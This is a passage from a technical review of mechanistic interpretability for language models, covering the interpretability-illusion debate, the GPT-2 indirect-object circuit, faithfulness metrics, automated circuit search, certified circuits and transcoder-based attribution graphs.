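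*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) accepts that such directions are common but rejects the label "illusion". It applies the test to the toy network's third number, which both sides agree is a sound direction. Any change at right angles to $(0, 2, 1)$ leaves the output the same, so the connected part of $(0, 0, 1)$ is only $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along that shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. This removes four-fifths of the effect, so the test counts a sound explanation as an illusion.

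The arithmetic is right for a vector of that length, but the formula for a patch requires a direction of length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make their case stronger. In fact it brings the output back to 5:

| Direction | Output, full direction | Connected part, not rescaled | Connected part, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third number (sound) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| First and second together (suspect) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

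Rescaling does not fix the test either, because the suspect direction then passes too. Without rescaling, both directions fail, and the sound one does worse. The toy network has a single output number, so the part of each direction that affects the output always points the same way, and the test cannot distinguish one direction from another. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in this network depend on the choice of axes. After a suitable rotation, the suspect direction becomes the one that carries the signal.

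The toy example proves that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway, but the case against the direction in GPT-2 has to rest on facts about GPT-2. It assumes that feed-forward layer 8 plays no real part in the task, which is less certain. The layer might contain two signals about the names' order that normally cancel, and a patch along one direction would separate them. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out but find it unlikely, because their analysis predicts a similar direction in every feed-forward layer that lies between two communicating components. They also replaced the layer's weights with random ones and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect than the original. This is their best evidence, because a layer with random weights has learned nothing about names.

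Wu and colleagues also object that the feed-forward result was never convincing enough to mislead anyone. The patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and their own experiment gave about 4%, compared with 70% for the residual stream. They would read 4% as a failure to find anything. They add that a large percentage fall in a logit lead can be trivial if the lead was tiny. But the average lead here was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a fall of 46.7% would bring the odds to roughly 6 to 1. That is a substantial effect for one component, though a researcher who insisted on changed predictions would not have been misled.

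The dispute also bears on editing. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching along this direction often switched the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part or patched the whole feed-forward layer. Wu and colleagues reply that a direction trained on one pair of facts will just learn to return the other answer. This is a fair criticism of the directions as explanations of recall, but it has less force against a second result, about ROME. In layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits were close to interventions along a single direction, and those interventions had almost no effect without their disconnected part. An edit is only supposed to change one fact, so it can succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that plays no part in recalling that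 fact. That would explain why Hase and colleagues found successful edits in so many layers.

The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), which adds that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where information at a position cannot bypass the patch, and then checking which components write to the direction and which read from it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want authors who patch activations to state their assumption that no dormant pathway has become active. None of the ten interpretability papers whose text they examined had a section stating such assumptions.

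## Circuit diagrams and how well they reproduce the model

A circuit diagram combines many tested connections into one picture. Each arrow represents a claim about one connection, and the whole diagram also implies that the components shown, connected as drawn, produce the behaviour more or less by themselves. Researchers test this second claim by switching off everything outside the diagram and comparing what is left with the whole model.

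### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for predicting the right name, such as "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Over 100,000 such prompts, the model favoured the right name over the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. One method that works is to find all the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. According to the diagram, seven classes of attention head do roughly this:

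| Class of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The word after the first "John" | Records that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals a repeat |
| Induction | The second "John" | Attends to the word after the first "John" and sends a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | The last word | Reads the signal and turns the name-movers' attention away from "John" |
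| Name-mover | The last word | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name-mover | The last word | Attends to names and lowers their logits |
| Backup name-mover | The last word | Raises the logit of "Mary" if the name-movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, taking corrupted activations from prompts that contained three different names. Three heads directly raised the right name's lead, and two lowered it. The three heads that raised it gave the right name 59% of their attention on average. To check whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

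The next step was to find out what directs the name-mover heads to "Mary". Four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads, affected the name-movers' query vectors. Corrupting only that connection moved the name-movers' attention towards the first "John". Further patching showed that the signal from the duplicate-token and induction heads is mainly about position. Replacing their output with that from sentences with a different position signal did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much. An attention map could not have separated the position information from the name information.

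Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name-movers and the lead fell by only 5%, because eight other heads had taken over. They speculate that the negative heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, a second mention of "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model favour the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while with an extra mention of "John" the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit. The diagram omits the feed-forward layers. Ablating any one of them usually did little harm, but when all those after the first layer were ablated together, the model could not do the task.

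### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit $C$, replacing each head's output with its average over the three-name prompts. The average lead for the right name fell from $F(M) = 3.56$ in the whole model $M$ to $F(C) = 3.10$ with only the circuit working normally, so the circuit kept 87% of the lead. This percentage is a faithfulness score, which tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour.

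Many later studies also subtract what the model can do with the circuit ablated. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write the normalised score as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of performance, such as the lead in logits, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the circuit components ablated. If the whole model has a lead of 4, the circuit a lead of 3 and the ablated model a lead of 2, the score is $(3-2)/(4-2) = 50\%$. Without subtracting the ablated model's lead, the score would be 75%, although the circuit restores only half of the lead that the ablation removes. The score can exceed 100% if the circuit has a larger lead than the whole model, and it is negative if the circuit has a smaller lead than the ablated model.

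A circuit can score 100% and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two parallel routes to the answer, either of which is enough for a lead of 3. A diagram of route 1 alone reproduces the full lead. But if we remove route 1 from both the diagram and the model, the diagram's lead drops to 0 while the model's stays at 3. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if no such gap appears, whichever set $K$ of its components we remove:

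$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

They call a circuit minimal if it has no idle parts. In a diagram that contains both routes, removing one component of route 1 changes nothing, because route 2 still works. The component's contribution appears only after we remove route 2. The test therefore requires, for each component $v$, at least one set $K$ of other components for which

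$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large}$$

The indirect-object circuit had mixed results. Each head changed the lead by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of $K$, which is a low bar. When random sets of heads or whole classes were removed, the circuit and the model still had similar leads. There are far too many sets to test them all, but a search for sets that widen the gap found differences of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original lead. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues usually could not interpret them.

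They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its lead was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's lead differed from the model's by 0.46. However, when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit, the model did much better because it still had its backup heads. Anyone choosing between the two circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore have picked the less complete one.

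### Automated search

Finding a circuit by hand takes a great deal of work, so researchers have automated the search. ACDC, from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues' *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), goes through the model's connections from the output back to the input. It replaces the activation on each connection with one from a corrupted prompt and drops the connection if the output hardly changes. This requires a separate run for every connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects much more cheaply from gradients:

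$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the clean activation, $a'$ is the corrupted one, and $L$ measures performance. This linear estimate can be badly wrong if performance does not change linearly with the activation. For example, a component may have levelled off at its clean activation, so the gradient there is almost zero even though replacing the activation would greatly reduce performance. EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. With either method, researchers usually rank the connections and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target faithfulness, often 80%.

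Researchers used to judge such methods by how much of a hand-made circuit they recovered. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) showed that this is unreliable, because a search can find nearly all the right components and still miss a connection on which the others depend. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. For a task about comparing years, the corresponding circuit reached only 51%.

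### Scores and the choice of ablation

The 87% for the indirect-object circuit also depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways. The score fell when they replaced activations with ones from single prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated heads at every token position instead of only at positions the diagram leaves out. It rose substantially when they cut individual connections instead of whole heads. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same method.

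The score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's lead by the model's. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's lead is 2 on both. Averaging the leads first gives $2/2.5 = 80\%$, but averaging the two percentages gives $(50\% + 200\%)/2 = 125\%$. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, and the other order gives a substantially higher score. Scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent, as expected when the model's own lead is close to zero. A good average can therefore hide many prompts on which the circuit and the model behave quite differently.

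Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that if a diagram specifies connections and token positions, the test should cut exactly the connections and positions that the diagram leaves out. For the indirect-object circuit, this test gives a median score well above 100%, so the diagram must be missing something that normally reduces the correct name's lead.

Other choices depend on what the researcher wants to explain. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but it can be left out if its activation is replaced with one from another prompt, because the positions are the same. Three search methods recovered the circuits in such models perfectly when the search and the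 reference circuit were based on the same kind of ablation, though they had appeared to make mistakes when the two differed. Miller and colleagues also recommend zero ablation for studying what makes GPT-2 output a name at all, and mean ablation for studying what makes it output one of the two names rather than the other.

Readers also need a standard for judging whether a single percentage is good. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three requirements into statistical tests: that the circuit preserves the behaviour, that the behaviour is localised in it, and that it has no unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into models by hand, were close to the ideal, but those discovered in trained transformers met the requirements to varying degrees.

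### Misranked circuits and context distortion

Researchers also use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often this leads to the wrong choice. They compared only circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit normally reproduces more of the model.

The faithfulness score in their main analysis measured how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the model's on 100 prompts. They checked this score against how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts or, for the task about years, how often it answered correctly. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on this second measure.

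The first experiment used variants of known circuits, made by swapping some connections or heads for others. With resampling, the score misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of variants on four tasks in ordinary language models, including the indirect-object task. With zero ablation, the error rate for the task about years rose from 4.4% to 53.4%.

The second experiment used circuits from automated searches. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task on different sets of prompts, then compared the distinct circuits it produced. Edge-SP, the fourth method in the table, uses training to choose which connections to keep. The last column shows how much worse the higher-scoring circuit did on the yardstick than the other circuit, averaged over misranked pairs.

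| Search method | Pairs misranked with resampling | Average loss when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit gives the components inside it inputs they would not receive in the intact model. Suppose circuit A contains a neuron that adds 3 to the right answer's lead, but only while a head outside the circuit supplies a steady background signal. Circuit B contains a neuron that adds 1 regardless. Zeroing everything outside each circuit removes the background signal, so A's neuron stops contributing and B gets the higher score, even though A's neuron adds more to the lead in the intact model.

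To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the second experiment and restored the normal activations of some connections outside the circuits. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections to find one that ranked the better circuit higher. They then checked the successful selections on new prompts. Restoring connections reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

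The weak point is the standard of comparison. Geng and colleagues measured agreement with the model's answers by running each circuit with resampled activations outside it, which also distorts the context. In the example above, if resampling disturbed the background signal, A could score worse than B on both measures. The pair would then count as correctly ranked, even though the wrong circuit had scored higher on both.

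This matters most for the figures of 13.2% to 24.4%. The score and the measure it was checked against used the same kind of replacement there, so the disagreements must come from the different prompts and from the fact that one compares probabilities and the other compares answers. Many of the disagreements probably involve pairs that were nearly tied. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one point means that three of 300 answers differed. A score with no information would misrank about half of the pairs that were not tied.

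The restoration experiment shows that outside signals can change which circuit has the higher score. However, the experiment still used the resampled measure to define which circuit was better, and 50 attempts give a close ranking many chances to flip. It would help to know how often the same search reverses pairs that were ranked correctly. Restored activations can also supply part of the answer, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore claim only a failure to rank circuits by behaviour, and do not say which circuit is the real mechanism.

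Ten small models that researchers built around known circuits provide better evidence, because we know independently which circuit is right. In one of them, the true circuit gave the model's answer 99.9% of the time. With zero ablation, the score misranked 72% of the pairs that compared this circuit with an altered version. In the misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit reproduced the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the other, on average. With resampling, the score misranked only 1.1% of the same pairs, so the severe failure was specific to zero ablation.

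### Different circuits from different prompts

An automated search can also return a different circuit when the prompts change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual indirect-object prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was typically about half the mean. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates was often larger than their mean, so the approximation added considerable noise.

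They then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on three tasks and three models, and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits (shared connections as a fraction of those in either circuit). The average overlap was 0.80 with paraphrased prompts and 0.79 with newly generated datasets. It was only 0.56 when they resampled the original prompts with replacement, which repeated some prompts and dropped others. Two circuits of 100 connections each with an overlap of 0.56 share 72 of them. Resampling leaves out about 37% of the prompts on average, which may be one reason it changed the circuits more than an entirely new dataset did.

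Changing the search settings had even larger effects. In a small Llama model, some circuits had an overlap of less than 0.1 with the typical one. But many of these circuits were poor explanations of the model. On the indirect-object task, they had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. The instability is a good reason to distrust those diagrams, but weaker evidence that the model has no stable mechanism.

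Circuits might also differ because the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts. Rai and colleagues first showed that a search can merge two mechanisms without any sign of it in the score. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as good as the separate circuits. Nearly all of its connections were also in at least one of them.

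The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences, and tested each variant's circuit on the others. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit. In 86 pairs only one of them did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found from questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues therefore suggest grouping prompts by the connections that seem to matter for them, then finding a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to be tested in the same way.

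Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reached the opposite conclusion about a copying task much like Huang's. They ran ACDC on prompts made of common or rare tokens and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits differed with token frequency, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, which suggests that the models don't use special machinery to copy rare tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency also gave different circuits. The researchers call this mismatch between the circuits' structure and function "phantom specialization" and attribute it to redundancy, since a search that deletes connections one by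 one may keep any of several that could do the same job.

To check whether their tests would miss a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same tests found the difference in those models. The tests could still miss very small effects, or specialisation within a component.

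The two studies are compatible. Rai and colleagues also tested a copying task, in which all nine pairs of circuits transferred in both directions. Copying may well rely on one mechanism and keeping track of boxes on several. In both studies, running each circuit on the other's prompts was much more informative than comparing the diagrams. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way.

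These tests have to cut individual connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, as many studies do, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. Keeping every outgoing connection can also give a lower score than keeping only the specified ones, as it did in Miller and colleagues' tests of the indirect-object circuit.

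### Certified circuits

If repeated searches disagree, one remedy is to keep only the connections on which they agree. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned this into a method with a mathematical guarantee. They delete each prompt from the dataset at random with probability $p$, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component is certified as part of the circuit if the searches include it with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, and certified as outside it if they exclude it that consistently. Otherwise the method makes no decision and leaves the component out. With 99.9% confidence, a certified decision stays the same for any dataset that differs from the original by at most $r$ added, deleted or substituted examples, where

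$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the formula gives $0.598/0.511 = 1.17$, which the brackets round down to 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Deleting more of the data each time strengthens the guarantee, but the search then needs a larger dataset to work well. The largest $r$ that Anani and colleagues report is 59.

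The method also produced smaller circuits. On the indirect-object task, the best certified circuit kept 12.9% of GPT-2 small's connections and answered every prompt correctly, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30% to do the same. On the task about years, the figures were 1% and 4%.

The guarantee covers changes in the dataset, but not a different kind of ablation or a paraphrase of every prompt. If the search makes the same mistake on every subset, the method will certify that mistake. The guarantee also covers only components on which the method reached a decision, so an undecided component could still enter the circuit after a small change to the data. Anani and colleagues contrast their guarantee with one by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, who prove that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to the input. So far that approach works only for small models and simple image datasets.

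*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) also provides confidence bounds for the score, which remain valid even if researchers keep checking the results and stop when they look good enough. Asiaee tested indirect-object circuits of 3 to 13 heads by copying their clean activations into corrupted runs. Each circuit restored between 95.9% and 97.2% of the correct name's lead over the other name, with bounds of about half a percentage point on either side.

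Three name-mover heads did almost as well as thirteen heads because their clean activations already contain what the earlier heads computed. The high score is accurate, but it does not show how the model determined which name to copy. Asiaee likewise distinguishes estimating a score reliably from establishing that it captures the mechanism.

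## Attribution graphs drawn from a substitute model

In most circuit diagrams, each box is an attention head or a whole feed-forward layer, which may do many jobs. An attribution graph has much smaller boxes, one for each feature active on a single prompt. Researchers get these features by training a substitute for part of the model, then draw the graph from the substitute. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

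### Training the substitute

A transcoder is a separate network that learns to turn a feed-forward layer's input into the same output as the layer itself. It has far more features than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ as the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the imitation $\hat{y}^\ell$ of the layer's output are

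$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{enc}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{dec}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the gap between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the real output, plus a sparsity penalty on active features.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Ameisen and colleagues then replaced all of the model's feed-forward layers with the transcoder and called the result the replacement model. It chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test was hard because it used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. But small errors at each layer also add up, so the replacement model is not accurate enough to explain a particular answer.

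### Freezing attention and adding error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local" replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, copy its attention weights and the divisors from layer normalisation, and hold these fixed. They also add an error node at every position and layer, which supplies the difference between the real feed-forward output and the transcoder's. The local replacement model's output then exactly matches the original's on that prompt.

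Freezing the attention weights makes the effect of one feature on another's input linear, but the resulting graph doesn't show why each head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph has arrows from the "Sally" in the prompt to the answer, but it omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that makes an induction head attend to "Sally". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

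Other work, including *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), directly studies the attention weights that the graph leaves unexplained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead reduces their number by training a model to attend to fewer positions. Across ten graphs, accounting for 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in GPT-2. The graph still does not explain the remaining attention weights.

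An error node has no incoming arrows, so nobody can trace a computation back through it. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused, but the graph could not show which parts of the request led to the refusal.

### Arrows, pruning and grouping

An arrow's value is one feature's activation multiplied by its effect per unit on the next feature. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and adds 0.5 per unit to a "say Austin" feature, the arrow between them has a value of 2. If the other arrows into "say Austin" are 1.5 and −0.5, its input is 3, because the arrows into a feature always add up to its input.

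The graph shows only active features, but a feature's inactivity can also matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question is about someone well known. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan leaves out these features unless a researcher thinks to add them.

The full graph can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output, counting indirect paths. For one prompt, which asked the model to complete an acronym, they report how the completeness score (the share of influence that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes) fell as they removed more nodes:

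| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Even a pruned graph is hard to read, so the researchers group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand. For example, they might combine three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts if only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. They tried automatic grouping but found no method that covered all their cases. The published diagrams usually show only the supernodes they found most interesting. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the supernodes shown account for, because the diagrams often omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognise a mathematics problem.

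### What the exact match is worth

Shi and colleagues point out that the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture, so the local replacement model matches the original exactly however bad the transcoder is. The match is therefore no evidence for the graph.

Suppose a layer squares its input and a transcoder doubles it. For an input of 3, the layer's output is 9, the transcoder's is 6, and the error node supplies the remaining 3. A transcoder that always gave zero would also match exactly, with an error node of 9. But the error node stays fixed when the input changes. At 4, the layer's output is 16, while the corrected transcoder gives 8 + 3 = 11. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

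### The checks on attribution graphs

Two of Ameisen and colleagues' scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features alone. The completeness score also counts partial explanations. It is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

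Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and that feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$, and the completeness score is $(1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.75)/(1 + 0.8) = 0.78$. Ameisen and colleagues report similar scores, 0.61 and 0.80, for their cross-layer transcoder on the 18-layer model. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78.

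Like the faithfulness scores for circuits, these two numbers measure how much of a result the diagram accounts for, but they come from arrows inside the substitute model. A transcoder with small errors would score well even if it reached the right outputs by a different method from the original model's.

Interventions on the original model are a better test. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the activations of later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. Part of this agreement comes from the procedure, because when researchers alter a feature and keep attention frozen, its direct effects on nearby layers have to match the arrows. Only the indirect effects test the graph. The comparison also used absolute sizes, so it did not check whether a feature raised or lowered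 another's activation as the graph showed.

Another test made the same small changes to the original model and the local replacement model, again with attention frozen in both. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The effects diverged over further layers, especially in size, and larger transcoders did no better. A short stretch of a graph is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of arrows from the prompt to the answer.

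In the case studies, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activations to change the output. They describe their choice of intervention strengths as somewhat ad hoc, and they usually reported the layer at which an intervention worked best.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, let attention change in response to their interventions, which they compared with controls. They used the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a Gemma-2 model completes with "Austin", and similar prompts for 49 other states. For each of the other states, they suppressed that state's features and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin to see whether the answer changed to "Austin".

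| Features amplified for the Dallas prompt | Answers changed to "Austin" |
|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 |
| Groups made by hand | 38 of 49 |
| Nodes with the most influence in the graph | 6 of 49 at best |
| Random features from the same layers | 0 of 49 |

Both kinds of grouping clearly captured something about the facts that influence alone did not, even though the handmade groups' part of the graph had a replacement score of only 0.30. But Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked, so the results show what the features can do under favourable conditions. The method was also much less successful at changing the model's answers about painters' first names, working for 18.9% of pairs.

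Their results also cast doubt on the common practice of suppressing a group of features and reporting that the answer became less likely. In three of the four subjects they tested, intervening on random features suppressed the original answer *more* than intervening on the labelled ones. Changing the answer to a specific new one is therefore much better evidence for a label than suppressing the original answer.

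### A substitute that memorises

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs by a different method from the layer's own, which Ameisen and colleagues call a failure of mechanistic faithfulness. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example in which the right method is known. The original network takes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two neurons per number:

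$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs with mostly zero entries, it learned almost exactly these neurons.

Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. The original has no special treatment for $p$, but the transcoder developed a feature for it:

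$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the feature's activation on $p$ is $3 - 2 = 1$, so it produces all of $p$ by itself. If only one of the three numbers is 1, the feature's activation is zero. This feature lowers the sparsity penalty because the transcoder needs one active feature for $p$ instead of three. Olah found that such features depended on both repeated data and pressure for sparsity. At 5% repetition, the transcoder had the memorised feature, and its features for the three separate numbers had shifted to be inactive on $p$.

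A graph for $p$ would therefore show one feature recognising a familiar input, although the original model handles the three numbers separately. Comparing the outputs on $p$ would not reveal this error, because they agree, but changing the input slightly would. If the first number falls to 0.9, the original's output begins (0.9, 1, 1), while the memorised feature alone gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes per unit of change in each input, captures this difference. For the first three numbers at $p$, the two Jacobians are

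$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{memorised}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah's proposed remedy is to penalise the squared difference between the two Jacobians during training. Computing them in full would be very expensive for a real model, but it is cheap to multiply both by a random vector $v$ and compare the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant:

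$$\lVert J_{\text{original}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \rVert^2$$

In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, though the features for the three numbers were still slightly off.

Olah presents the work as preliminary and mentions two difficulties. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty by adding features with large weights that are barely active, which would change its Jacobian but hardly affect its output. A perfect Jacobian match may also be undesirable. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, its Jacobian will contain traces of those other concepts, and a good explanation should leave them out.

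### Several steps redrawn as one

Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong by skipping steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this with a network built by hand to compute a logical formula in two steps. The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each 1 or −1, and computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer tests each pair, with neurons such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$, and the second combines the results.

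With enough pressure for sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table, in which first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph drawn from it would show arrows from the inputs to both the intermediate results and the answer, but none from the intermediate results to the answer, wrongly implying that blocking the intermediate results would not change the answer.

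The training penalty favours this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of the vectors a feature writes. Vectors written to different layers are treated as being at right angles, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total length of 4. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to later layers adds little to the penalty.

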